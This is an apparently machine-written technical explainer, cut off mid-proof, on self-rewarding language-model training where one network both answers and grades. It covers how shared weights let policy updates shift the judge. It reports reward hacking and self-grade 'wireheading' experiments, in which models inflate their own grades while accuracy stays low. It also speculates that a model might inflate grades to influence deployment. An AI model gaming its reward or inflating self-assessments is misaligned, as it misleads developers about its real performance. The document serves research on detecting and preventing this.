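# Shared weights between policy and judge as an implicit channel for reward tampering

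## How one model comes to act and to judge itself

Self-rewarding training improves a language model with scores that the same model produces. The model writes several answers to a question, then grades each one under a second prompt. A training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high grades more likely. The older practice uses one network to write the answers and another to score them. Developers train the scoring network on human preferences and then leave it unchanged. When one network does both jobs, an adjustment meant to improve the answers also alters the network that will grade the next ones, even if nobody intended to change the grading.

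### Roles, weights and gradient steps

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The *policy* is the model in its role of producing answers. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the possible answers to each question, and the model answers by sampling from it. The *judge* is the model in its role of scoring answers, and its scores serve as the training reward. One network can fill both roles.

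A network's response to an input depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers. A large model has billions of them, and training changes only these numbers. The *gradient* of a quantity gives, for each weight, the rate at which the quantity changes as that weight changes. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises the quantity. In reinforcement learning, that quantity is the expected reward. The usual update, the *policy gradient*, makes answers with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely.

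A training step computed from a handful of answers also changes how the network responds to other inputs, because those inputs pass through the same weights. Developers rely on this effect because it lets training on a few thousand questions improve answers to questions outside the training set.

### One round of the loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, is the standard early example. The team started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The resulting model, M1, could both answer and grade, and it was the starting point for repeated rounds of training.

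A separate, fixed model wrote new questions, and the current model sampled four answers to each. The same model then graded each answer separately, using a prompt with instructions to award up to five points, one each for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity, and to justify the total briefly. Because the grades varied between samples, the model graded each answer three times and the researchers averaged the scores. They used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the four answers as a preference pair, dropping the pair if the scores were equal. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

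The weights changed only at the last step, through direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs instead of numerical rewards. For a question $x$ with a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

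Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the reference. The loss falls when the winner's probability, relative to the reference copy, grows faster than the loser's. Training M1 on its own pairs produced M2, which then answered and graded in the next round to produce M3.

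Many newer systems skip the pairs and turn the scores into *advantages*, which say how far each answer stands above or below the others in its group. A common formula, which Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, use for models that read images, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four answers receive grades of 4, 3, 3 and 2. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update pushes the first answer up, pushes the last one down and leaves the middle two alone. DPO would have used the same first and last answers as its pair.

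*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2026) formalizes the whole loop using a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a judge $r_\theta$. Both use the same parameters $\theta$, so an update meant to improve the policy also changes the judge.

Yuan and colleagues counted on this. Their models' answers improved a good deal by the tests of early 2024. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, where GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 20.44% for M3. More important here, the models also became better judges. On a held-out set of human-written answers that people had ranked, M1's grades put two answers in the same order as people did 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. Grading improved even though the rounds that produced M2 and M3 contained no new grading examples, only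 pairs of ordinary answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better.

The gain is modest, and not every measure shows it. Of the answers the model scored a perfect five, the share that people had also ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2% in the last round. The test also used answers written by people, whereas the judge's job was to grade the model's own, whose average length more than doubled between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues pointed to the known link between length and estimated quality, and left open whether the policy could learn to exploit the judge. Their experiment does show that training on answers alone can measurably change the judge, in this case mostly for the better.

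### Why developers do it

Developers use one model as both policy and judge partly to save memory. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as holding at least four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy of it, a reward model, and a critic that predicts rewards. The paper estimates that this takes more than three times the memory of ordinary fine-tuning. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one model to both write and compare answers, which removed the need for a separate reward model. By their count, this cut the parameters in memory from three times the size of the base model to twice.

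Human labels also cost money, and Yuan and colleagues thought they limit how well a reward model can judge. A reward model trained on human preferences may judge no better than the people who supplied them, and once frozen it cannot improve as the policy does. A judge inside the policy might improve along with it.

The reason for having a model judge itself that has grown most in importance since then is the shortage of checkable answers. A program can run a unit test or check a number against a solution, but it can't check whether a reply handled an ethical dilemma well. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *SIGMA*. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model a written statement of how it should behave, and had it invent dilemmas, write grading criteria and grade its own responses. Reinforcement learning on those grades reduced the rate of unethical actions from 79.1%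 to 9.0% on an outside test in which an email agent faces replacement. A simpler variant, which only trained the model to imitate the best-graded responses, reduced the rate to 3.8%. Self-judging can evidently teach a model something useful, at least when the grades are based on a detailed document.

Other developers also have models judge their own outputs where the available checks fall short. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a blog post about the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, the policy acts as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. *AudioRSI* (2026), which concerns models that reason about sound, keeps a check on the final answer and has the model compare its own reasoning paths to distinguish those that the check treats as equal.

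### How much the two roles share

"The model judges itself" can describe different arrangements of weights, and in only some of them can an update to the policy also change the judge.

Policy and judge share the most when they are one network given two different prompts, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues. The same weights write answers and grade them, so an update to the policy directly changes the judge. Some systems also train the judging role deliberately, as in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), but the judge changes even when the gradient comes only from the answers. Results from Lee and colleagues give some idea of how the two skills interact. A model that they trained only to compare answers agreed with human preferences 66.49% of the time. Adding training on ordinary answers raised this to 68.32%. When they added more answers from a different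 source, the model's win rate as a writer rose from 5.78% to 20.26%, but its accuracy as a judge fell to 67.84%. The drop of about half a point is small, and Lee and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the two data sources, but in this case the model became a better writer without becoming a better judge.

In a looser arrangement, the policy and the judge share a body but have separate output heads, which are small final layers that turn the network's internal representation into an output. One head produces the next word, and another can produce a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the most common kind of reward model as a language model with a small added head. If policy training changes the shared body, it also affects the judge, even though the scoring head keeps its own weights, because that head now receives a different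 representation. Freezing the body prevents this.

A value head, which according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) often shares the policy's body, estimates how much reward the policy will collect. It is not a judge, because it doesn't set the reward, but it does illustrate how roles can interfere with each other. When Santacroce and colleagues made the policy and such a predictor share one set of trainable weights, the average win rate of a model with 7 billion parameters was 46.5%, against 55.5% with separate sets. They suspected that combining the two had made an already unstable algorithm worse.

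A policy and a judge can share most of their weights without policy training changing the judge, if they use separate adapters on a frozen base model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay fixed, and software can switch it on or off. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki gave one base model two adapters. They trained the judge's adapter on labelled examples and froze it, then let reinforcement learning update only the policy's adapter. Policy updates therefore cannot change what the judge computes for a given answer, and adding the second role takes almost no extra memory. Santacroce and colleagues obtained the same protection by computing the reward with all adapters switched off, using only the unchanging base and its scoring head.

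With two separate networks, as in standard RLHF, updating the policy cannot change the judge's weights either, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's flaws. Santacroce and colleagues froze the reward model in their experiments, yet on one dataset of technical questions the policies often learned to repeat their answers, which the researchers regard as exploiting flaws in the reward model.

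The risk comes from weights that the judge uses and the policy update changes. The two roles can share nearly all their weights and be safe from this effect, as long as training doesn't change the shared ones.

### A live judge and a saved copy

When one network both acts and grades under different prompts, developers have to choose which version of it does the grading. A *live judge* uses the latest weights, while a *frozen judge* is a saved copy that stays fixed as the policy trains. The two judges start with identical weights, which differ after the first update.

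Lee and colleagues start the policy and the judge from the same model, then keep the judge frozen while the policy trains. The judge takes no additional memory because it is also the reference model that DPO requires. A frozen judge cannot improve, which was Yuan and colleagues' criticism of reward models, but it need not perform badly. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the model trained with its own frozen copy as judge won 44.9% of its comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for the model trained with standard RLHF.

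Many systems fall in between, with a judge that stays fixed within a round and changes from one round to the next. Yuan and colleagues had M1 grade all the answers for a round, trained it on the resulting pairs to produce M2, and then used M2 as the next judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, assumes the same schedule but a simpler reward, the log probability that the round's starting model assigns to an answer. In such a loop, a policy update affects the judge after a delay of one round. A comparison between a live and a frozen judge therefore can't show a difference in the first round, when both are the same model, so Zhu and colleagues start their comparison from a first update that both versions share.

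A system's description does not always make clear whether the judge's weights change with the policy's during training. *AudioRSI* calls its critic a copy of the policy's weights, and Zhang and colleagues use the single symbol π for both the model that learns and the model that grades. Neither description is enough by itself to settle the question. Even a saved copy stays fixed only until it is refreshed, and each refresh brings in the effects of all policy updates since the previous copy.

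### Hacking, tampering and the case in between

Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing what the designers wanted. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed its judge rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20.

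Reward tampering means that a system influences the reward function, so that the same answer would receive a different score. Formal definitions add a condition about what the function was supposed to measure. The textbook example is an agent that rewrites the program that computes its reward.

When a policy and its judge share weights, a policy update may change the score the judge gives to the same answer, as tampering would. But the update was meant only to improve the answers, and the model need not have taken any action directed at its own grading, so it is unclear whether the change counts as tampering with the reward function. It is also unclear whether either of two proposed remedies for tampering applies. Under current-reward-function optimization, an agent chooses its actions according to its current reward function, whatever that function may later become. Under decoupled approval,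 it learns from feedback on a query action sampled independently of the action it takes. Both proposals address an agent's incentives or the effect of its actions on the feedback, but here the training step itself changes the judge.

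## When the model's own grade is one of its trained outputs

A model has the most direct influence over its reward when it writes an answer and then a grade, the grade is used as the reward, and training reinforces both. Training can then raise the reward by changing the grade without changing the answer. The loop that Yuan and colleagues built gave the model less direct influence, because the pairs used to update its weights contained only answers.

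### Choosing an answer and a grade

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026), Africa and Ting describe this arrangement as a self-grading decision process. Wireheading here means manipulating the measurement that produces one's reward. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of looking for food.

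The state $s$ is the prompt and the history so far. An action is a pair $(y, g)$, where $y$ is the response and $g$ is a grade between 0 and 1. The intended reward, $R^*(s,y)$, is the true quality of the response, which the model never observes. The implemented reward is $g$.

Africa and Ting prove a lemma about a wider class of cases, in which an agent's reward depends on a measurement that some actions change directly. They call an action task-focused if it affects the measurement only by changing the state of the world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They assume that some manipulating action $a_w$ is available in every state and yields an expected reward of 1, and that no task-focused action yields more than some $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. Under these assumptions, manipulating is strictly better than any task-focused action in every state.

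For the proof, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. An agent that manipulates at every step collects 1 each time, for a total of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. No policy can beat this, because no reward exceeds 1. An agent that starts with a task-focused action $a$ gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now. From the next step on it can at best collect the same maximum, discounted by one step, which is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The total from constant manipulation splits in the same way, into 1 now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. So

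$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

The future terms cancel, so the agent loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ by taking one honest step, whatever the weight on future rewards. If the best honest reward is 0.8, the loss is at least 0.2.

The lemma's conclusion follows mostly from its assumptions, which self-grading easily satisfies. The manipulating action is $(y, 1)$, where the model gives full marks to whatever it has written. An honest grade would stay near $R^*(s,y)$, which is below 1 on average if the answers are imperfect. But the reward does not depend on $y$, so nonsense with full marks gets the same reward as an excellent answer with full marks. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades without predicting worse answers, since an agent that maximizes this reward would be indifferent to their quality. The lemma describes only the best policy under this reward,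 which a short training run may never reach.

### What training did to the grades

Africa and Ting tested the effects of training on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Training changed only small LoRA adapters attached to the models' attention layers.

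The experiment had three conditions. In *Control*, the model wrote an answer and the reward was the answer's true score. In *Honest*, the model also graded its answer, but the reward was still the true score. In *Selfgrade*, its grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same two-step prompt, so a difference between them comes from the grade's control over the reward.

The training algorithm was REINFORCE, a simple form of policy gradient. With $x$ for the prompt, each round moves the weights in the direction of

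$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) + \log \pi_\theta(g|x,y)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. The first logarithm belongs to the answer and the second to the grade. Suppose that the average is 0.7 and the model gives an answer 0.9. In Selfgrade, the surplus of 0.2 makes both the answer and the grade of 0.9 more likely, whether or not the answer was any good. High grades become more common, the average rises, and soon only still higher grades beat it. The model need not have learned that its grade sets its reward. It is enough that grades vary from one sample to the next and that the update favours the high ones.

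In Honest, the update also includes the grade's tokens (the units of text a model produces one at a time), but the reward depends only on the answer. For any given answer, the update gives high and low grades the same weight, so its direct effects on the grade cancel out on average.

On summarization, Llama's reward in Selfgrade climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the mean grade minus the mean accuracy. On summarization, it reached about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest, where a high grade earned no reward. On sentiment, Selfgrade produced inflation of about 0.20. Honest produced almost none on sentiment or arithmetic, and its grades were sometimes too low.

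The comparison makes a good case that control over the reward inflates grades, but the size of the effect on summarization is less certain. At most 0.37 of the 0.92 gap in Selfgrade is due to that control, and part of the 0.37 probably reflects poorer summaries. If accuracy in Honest was close to the 0.20 of Control, the mean grade in Honest was about 0.75. In that case, grades in Selfgrade were only about 0.2 higher, and the rest of the 0.37 came from lower accuracy. Even a fair grade could be well above the ROUGE score, because ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. Some of the 0.55 gap in Honest, which Africa and Ting interpret as baseline overconfidence, could therefore come from the metric.

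Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because a guaranteed reward is more attractive when honest work is likely to earn little. A simpler explanation is that accuracy limits how large inflation can be. The mean grade cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, a ceiling that Zhou derives for the share of answers a judge accepts. The summarizing model had an accuracy of 0.05 and nearly reached its ceiling of 0.95. A model that classified 80% of film reviews correctly and always gave itself full marks would show inflation of only 0.20. The sentiment figure may therefore be lower because the task is easier, not because the model grades itself less generously.

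Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting infer that a sufficiently capable model may treat correct answers and high grades as separate rewards that add together. In Selfgrade, though, a correct answer earns no extra reward once the grade is at its maximum. Mistral may instead have kept a skill it had from the start, or improved early in training, when its grades still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

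A reader noticed that Llama's arithmetic accuracy seemed to rise at the end of the 500 rounds. One of the researchers replied that the rise was within wide error bands and that a longer run would be worth trying. The update rule gives little reason to expect a recovery, because when every grade is 1, the running average $b$ also approaches 1, $r - b$ approaches 0, and learning stops for both answers and grades.

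### The grade as an action

In this experiment the model outputs the grade as well as the answer, and training selects both in the same way. Grades can inflate even if the model only becomes more likely to write a top mark after its own answer to this kind of prompt. Its grading of a stranger's essay, or of the same summary under another prompt, need not change. Africa and Ting measured the grades that models gave to their own new answers, and did not have them grade a fixed set of texts before and after training. Their results therefore show that a policy can learn to report high grades, but not whether its judgement of other text changed.

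Reinforcing the grade's tokens does no harm in itself if the reward for the grade depends on its accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. They set the reward to

$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Claiming certainty earns $2p - 1$ instead. A model that is right a fifth of the time would get 0.04 for honesty and −0.6 for full marks, whereas Selfgrade would pay it 0.2 and 1. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

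On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this reward reduced calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively, but the confidence of the model trained for correctness alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain would be expected to produce these figures. A self-grade can therefore be badly inflated even when it never influenced the reward.

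Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, warn that the same can happen on open-ended questions if training rewards only answer quality, leaving self-grades free to drift towards an overconfident constant. To prevent this, they had a separate model, GPT-5.4, score each answer for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and rewarded the trained model partly for predicting those scores. In a second phase, they inserted the outside judge's scores into the model's responses and trained only on those score tokens. On WildBench, a test of open-ended requests, their measure of agreement with the judge rose from 0.504 to 0.609, while answer quality rose slightly, from 0.560 to 0.567. Both experiments use a standard from outside the model, known answers in one case and a stronger judge in the other, and self-grading was meant to avoid the expense of obtaining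 one.

### Larger models, and models that grade each other

Africa and Ting tested two fairly small models on three tasks, and they say that larger models might resist inflation or exploit the grade more subtly. Raising a number is also much simpler than the manipulation an agent with many tools could attempt. Africa and Ting recommend separating the grade from the reward, which they call decoupling (decoupled approval is a different proposal). They doubt that this would be enough for a model that understands its situation, though their experiment doesn't test this concern. Such a model might inflate its grades to win people's trust or to influence whether a company deploys it, even if the grades never entered its reward.

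Having another model do the grading might not prevent inflated grades. When a reader asked whether Llama and Mistral would inflate their grades if each graded the other, one of the researchers guessed that they would. The researcher considered this an indirect form of wireheading, in which the signal returns through the other model, and thought that showing it would take harder tasks, because grades on easy ones would reach the maximum too soon.

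That guess depends on what the training reinforces. If Llama's grade sets only Mistral's reward, a generous grade doesn't raise Llama's own reward in that round. As in Honest, the direct effects of training on Llama's grading would cancel out on average. Grades could still rise if one model's generous grading made the other more generous later, or if each learned to write answers that the other overrates.

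### Leaving the grade out of the loss

A developer could also keep the self-grade as the reward but exclude its tokens from the loss. This removes the second logarithm from the update, leaving $(g - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, so training no longer directly reinforces high grades.

No experiment here does exactly this with a self-grade, but *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close on mathematics problems. Its models earned reward when their final answer agreed with the other answers they had sampled for the same problem. Under ordinary training with a majority vote, the models eventually gave the same final answer to entire batches of different problems, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Training stayed stable when the researchers kept an agreement-based reward but blocked the update on the final answer's tokens. It also stayed stable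 when they applied a quarter of the usual update to those tokens, but accuracy gradually declined with half and quickly collapsed with three quarters.

Training evidently went wrong most easily at the tokens that determine the reward. A self-grade is even more vulnerable, because a model can give itself full marks in a single response, while an agreement reward also depends on its other samples. So a quarter of the usual update may not be safe for grades.

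Even when the grade is fully excluded from the trained outputs, the answer's reward still rises with the grade, so training can favor answers that benefit from grading errors. Zhou trained models on their own verdicts, then had the judge from before training assess wrong answers produced before and after it. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion-parameter model, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Because the judge was the same both times, the whole increase came from changes in the answers.

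On tasks without a definite answer, the model would also learn to satisfy its own preferences. A reader of Africa and Ting's work argued that a model that graded summaries sincerely would adapt to its own idea of a good summary rather than to that of the people who read them. Excluding the grade's tokens from training does not keep the grading fixed, because the answer and the grade still share weights.

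## How a training step on the answers changes the judge

A self-rewarding model can raise its average score by writing different answers or by scoring the same answers differently. The gradient of the expected reward has one term for each. Most systems train using only the first term, but these updates still change how the model scores answers because the policy and judge share weights.

### The two terms of the gradient

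As before, the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the judge $r_\theta$ share the weights $\theta$. The question stays the same throughout, so $\pi_\theta(y)$ is simply the probability of answer $y$, and $r_\theta(y)$ is its score. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r_\theta(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r_\theta(y).$$

Each summand is a product of two quantities that depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two parts. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla\log\pi_\theta$, both parts are averages over the policy's answers:

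$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{direct term}}.$$

The policy term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the scores as fixed. The direct term changes the judge so that it gives the same answers higher scores, whether they are good or bad.

*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual derivation of the policy gradient assumes the direct term is zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues needed the term because they were training language models to be judges. Their reward is mainly the negative squared difference between the model's predicted grade and a known correct grade, so the direct term pulls the prediction towards the correct grade. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average correlation with the correct grades by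 8.4 points over supervised fine-tuning. A self-judging loop usually has no correct grade, and without one the direct term pulls scores up.

The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting included the direct term in another form. If the judge samples a grade $g$, then $r_\theta(y)$ is the average grade, and its gradient is $\mathbb{E}[g\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(g|y)]$. The second logarithm in their update estimates this gradient, so reinforcing the grade's tokens amounts to following the direct term.

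A developer can remove the direct term by treating the score as a fixed number during the update, which makes it a *detached reward*. Often there is no direct term to remove, because a program reads the score from text the judge has written, such as "4 out of 5", and no gradient flows back through that text.

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) describe a detached reward with shared weights in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. They train one 14-billion-parameter model in two roles, using different prompts. As a "controller", it proposes sequences of clinical decisions for a patient, and as a policy, it writes its own sequence and a final answer. A correct answer earns a point, plus a bonus if its sequence resembles the controller's proposals. The proposals, answers and rewards stay fixed during each optimizer step. The controller then uses the updated weights to draw new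 proposals for the next step, so training on the answers can affect later bonuses.

The controller is only partly a self-judge, because its proposals count for more when they match reference sequences from medical guidelines, and every step also trains it on those references. The resulting model reached a weighted accuracy of 82.5 on a test of cancer guidelines, compared with 80.1 for a model trained only on correct answers. This comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the second model received no bonus.

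### Spillover through the shared weights

Suppose the weights move by $\eta g$, where $g$ is the policy term and $\eta$ is the step size. For any answer $y'$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$r_{\theta+\eta g}(y') - r_\theta(y') \;\approx\; \eta\,\nabla r_\theta(y')\cdot g.$$

This change in the judge's score is the *spillover*. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. The answer $y'$ does not have to be in the training batch. The training step does not use the gradient $\nabla r_\theta(y')$, which is needed only to predict the change.

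For a batch of $n$ answers with advantages $A_i$, the prediction becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\;\nabla r_\theta(y')\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

Training on an answer with a positive advantage raises the judge's score for $y'$ if the weight changes that make the answer more likely also, on balance, make the judge more favourable to $y'$. If the advantage is negative, training on that same answer lowers the score.

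The dot product could easily be positive when both roles draw on the same knowledge. Suppose a model sometimes answers "Sydney" and sometimes "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. It writes "Sydney", and its judge approves. The update strengthens the association that produced this answer. The judging prompt probably relies on the same association, so the judge will approve of "Sydney" more readily next time. The same would have happened with "Canberra" if the model had written that and the judge had approved. The product could also be negative. For example, training a model to write carefully checked answers might make it a stricter judge and lower the scores of the answers that earned the reward.

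The product is exactly zero if the judge uses none of the weights that the step changes, as when the two roles have separate adapters on a frozen base. Otherwise it depends on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them. If the score is a probability $r = \sigma(z)$, its gradient is $r(1-r)\nabla z$. The factor $r(1-r)$ is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a score of 0.99, so, other things equal, the step changes a score near 0.5 much more than one near 0.99.

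A shift in the scores doesn't always affect later training. With the group advantages described earlier, adding 0.1 to all four scores leaves every advantage the same, because the formula subtracts the mean. The reported reward could therefore rise while the updates stayed the same. Halving the differences between the scores also changes almost nothing, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Spillover changes what the policy learns when it changes the order of the answers or the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores, or when so many scores reach the maximum that the answers tie.

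### An example with two answers

A model with three weights and two possible answers, A and B, is small enough to work out by hand. The policy writes A with probability $\sigma(u+s)$. The judge gives A a score of $\sigma(w+cs)$ and always gives B 0.5. The policy and the judge share the weight $s$, and the constant $c$ sets how $s$ affects the judge.

At the start $u=s=0$ and $w=0.4$, so the two answers are equally likely and the judge slightly prefers A, at 0.599. The step size is 4, which is unrealistically large but makes the changes visible.

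With a detached reward, the gradient for $u$ and for $s$ is the derivative of A's probability, $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, times A's lead over B, 0.0987, which gives 0.0247 for each. The gradient for $w$ is zero. The step moves $u$ and $s$ to 0.0987. A's probability becomes $\sigma(0.197)=0.549$ regardless of $c$, while its score becomes $\sigma(0.4+0.0987c)$.

| | Probability of A | Score of A | Expected reward |
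|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.549 |
| Detached reward, $c=1$ | 0.549 | 0.622 | 0.567 |
| Detached reward, $c=0$ | 0.549 | 0.599 | 0.554 |
| Detached reward, $c=-1$ | 0.549 | 0.575 | 0.541 |
| Direct term kept, $c=1$ | 0.663 | 0.811 | 0.707 |

The spillover formula predicts a change in A's score of 0.0237 up or down. The actual changes are +0.0235 and −0.0239.

With $c=1$, the expected reward rises by 0.018. Only 0.005 of this comes from writing A more often at the old scores. Most of the rest comes from the judge scoring A higher, although no gradient passed through the judge. With $c=-1$, the expected reward falls, and it would fall even with a tiny step. A detached step can lower the reward that training reports because it does not follow the gradient of $J$.

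Keeping the direct term moves $w$, which the policy doesn't use, from 0.4 to 0.881, and also moves $s$ further. A's score rises by 0.213, about nine times as much as with the detached reward. Detaching is clearly worthwhile here, though the ratio depends on the numbers chosen.

The three detached cases move further apart if the steps continue. With $c=0$, A's probability approaches 1 and its score stays at 0.599. With $c=1$, both approach 1. With $c=-1$, each step lowers A's score until it equals B's at $s=0.4$. Training then stops, with A at a probability of 0.690. The shared weight therefore affects both the final policy and how high the judge's scores become. Whether this is good depends on which answer is really better, which the example doesn't specify. If B is better, the change in the judge limits the damage when $c=-1$ and speeds it up when $c=1$.

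Dash, Clavier and colleagues (*Soft-SVeRL*, 2026) describe the same ambiguity in a language model. Their judge compares each answer with a checklist, such as whether it has exactly three bullet points, and the reward is based on the share of items it approves. They argue that with shared weights the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the judge becomes more permissive, and that nothing in ordinary training favors the first. This is true of the full gradient. With a detached reward, no component of the step directly raises scores, so the judge becomes more permissive only if the spillover happens to push it in that direction.

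When Dash and colleagues trained a model this way without safeguards, its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They consider this consistent with "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly everything and the policy has nothing to learn from. In another run, with the untrained starting model as a separate judge, accuracy was practically unchanged at 73.8% after 200 steps. The runs differed in length. In the first, both roles also trained jointly on the judge's own signal, so the drop may combine the direct term with spillover.

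### When a step improves the judge and when it harms it

The spillover formula predicts whether a score will rise or fall, but not whether the change makes it more accurate. Zhu and colleagues therefore introduce an outside evaluator, which they call an oracle, and prove two propositions about a single training step.

Training uses two DPO-type losses. The answer-quality loss, $L_{\mathrm{AQ}}$, falls as the model comes to prefer the answers that the oracle rates higher. The second loss, $L_{\mathrm{SRF}}$, falls as the model, acting as judge, comes to prefer the verdict that agrees with the oracle over the opposite verdict. SRF stands for *self-reward fidelity*, which measures how often the judge agrees with the oracle on answers that the current policy produces. Training lowers a loss, so the steps now go against the gradient.

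Proposition 4.1 concerns answer training with correct labels. Assume that $L_{\mathrm{SRF}}$ is differentiable at the current weights $\theta_t$, and take one step $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L_{\mathrm{AQ}}$. If the gradients are positively aligned, meaning that

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{AQ}}\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{SRF}} > 0,$$

then $L_{\mathrm{SRF}}(\theta_{t+1}) < L_{\mathrm{SRF}}(\theta_t)$ for every sufficiently small step size. Training on the answers improves the judge, at least by this loss. For the proof, call the dot product $k$. The loss changes by $-\eta k$ plus a remainder that shrinks faster than $\eta$. Once $\eta$ is small enough, the remainder is less than half of $\eta k$ and cannot cancel the improvement.

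Proposition 4.2 concerns training on the judge's own unreliable labels. These replace $L_{\mathrm{AQ}}$ by a corrupted loss $\tilde L_{\mathrm{AQ}}$, and the step follows the gradient of that loss instead. Suppose that

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{SRF}}\cdot\nabla\tilde L_{\mathrm{AQ}} \le -\gamma$$

for some $\gamma>0$. Suppose also that the gradient of $L_{\mathrm{SRF}}$ changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move. Then the judge's loss rises by at least

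$$\eta\gamma - \frac{\beta}{2}\eta^2\|\nabla\tilde L_{\mathrm{AQ}}\|^2.$$

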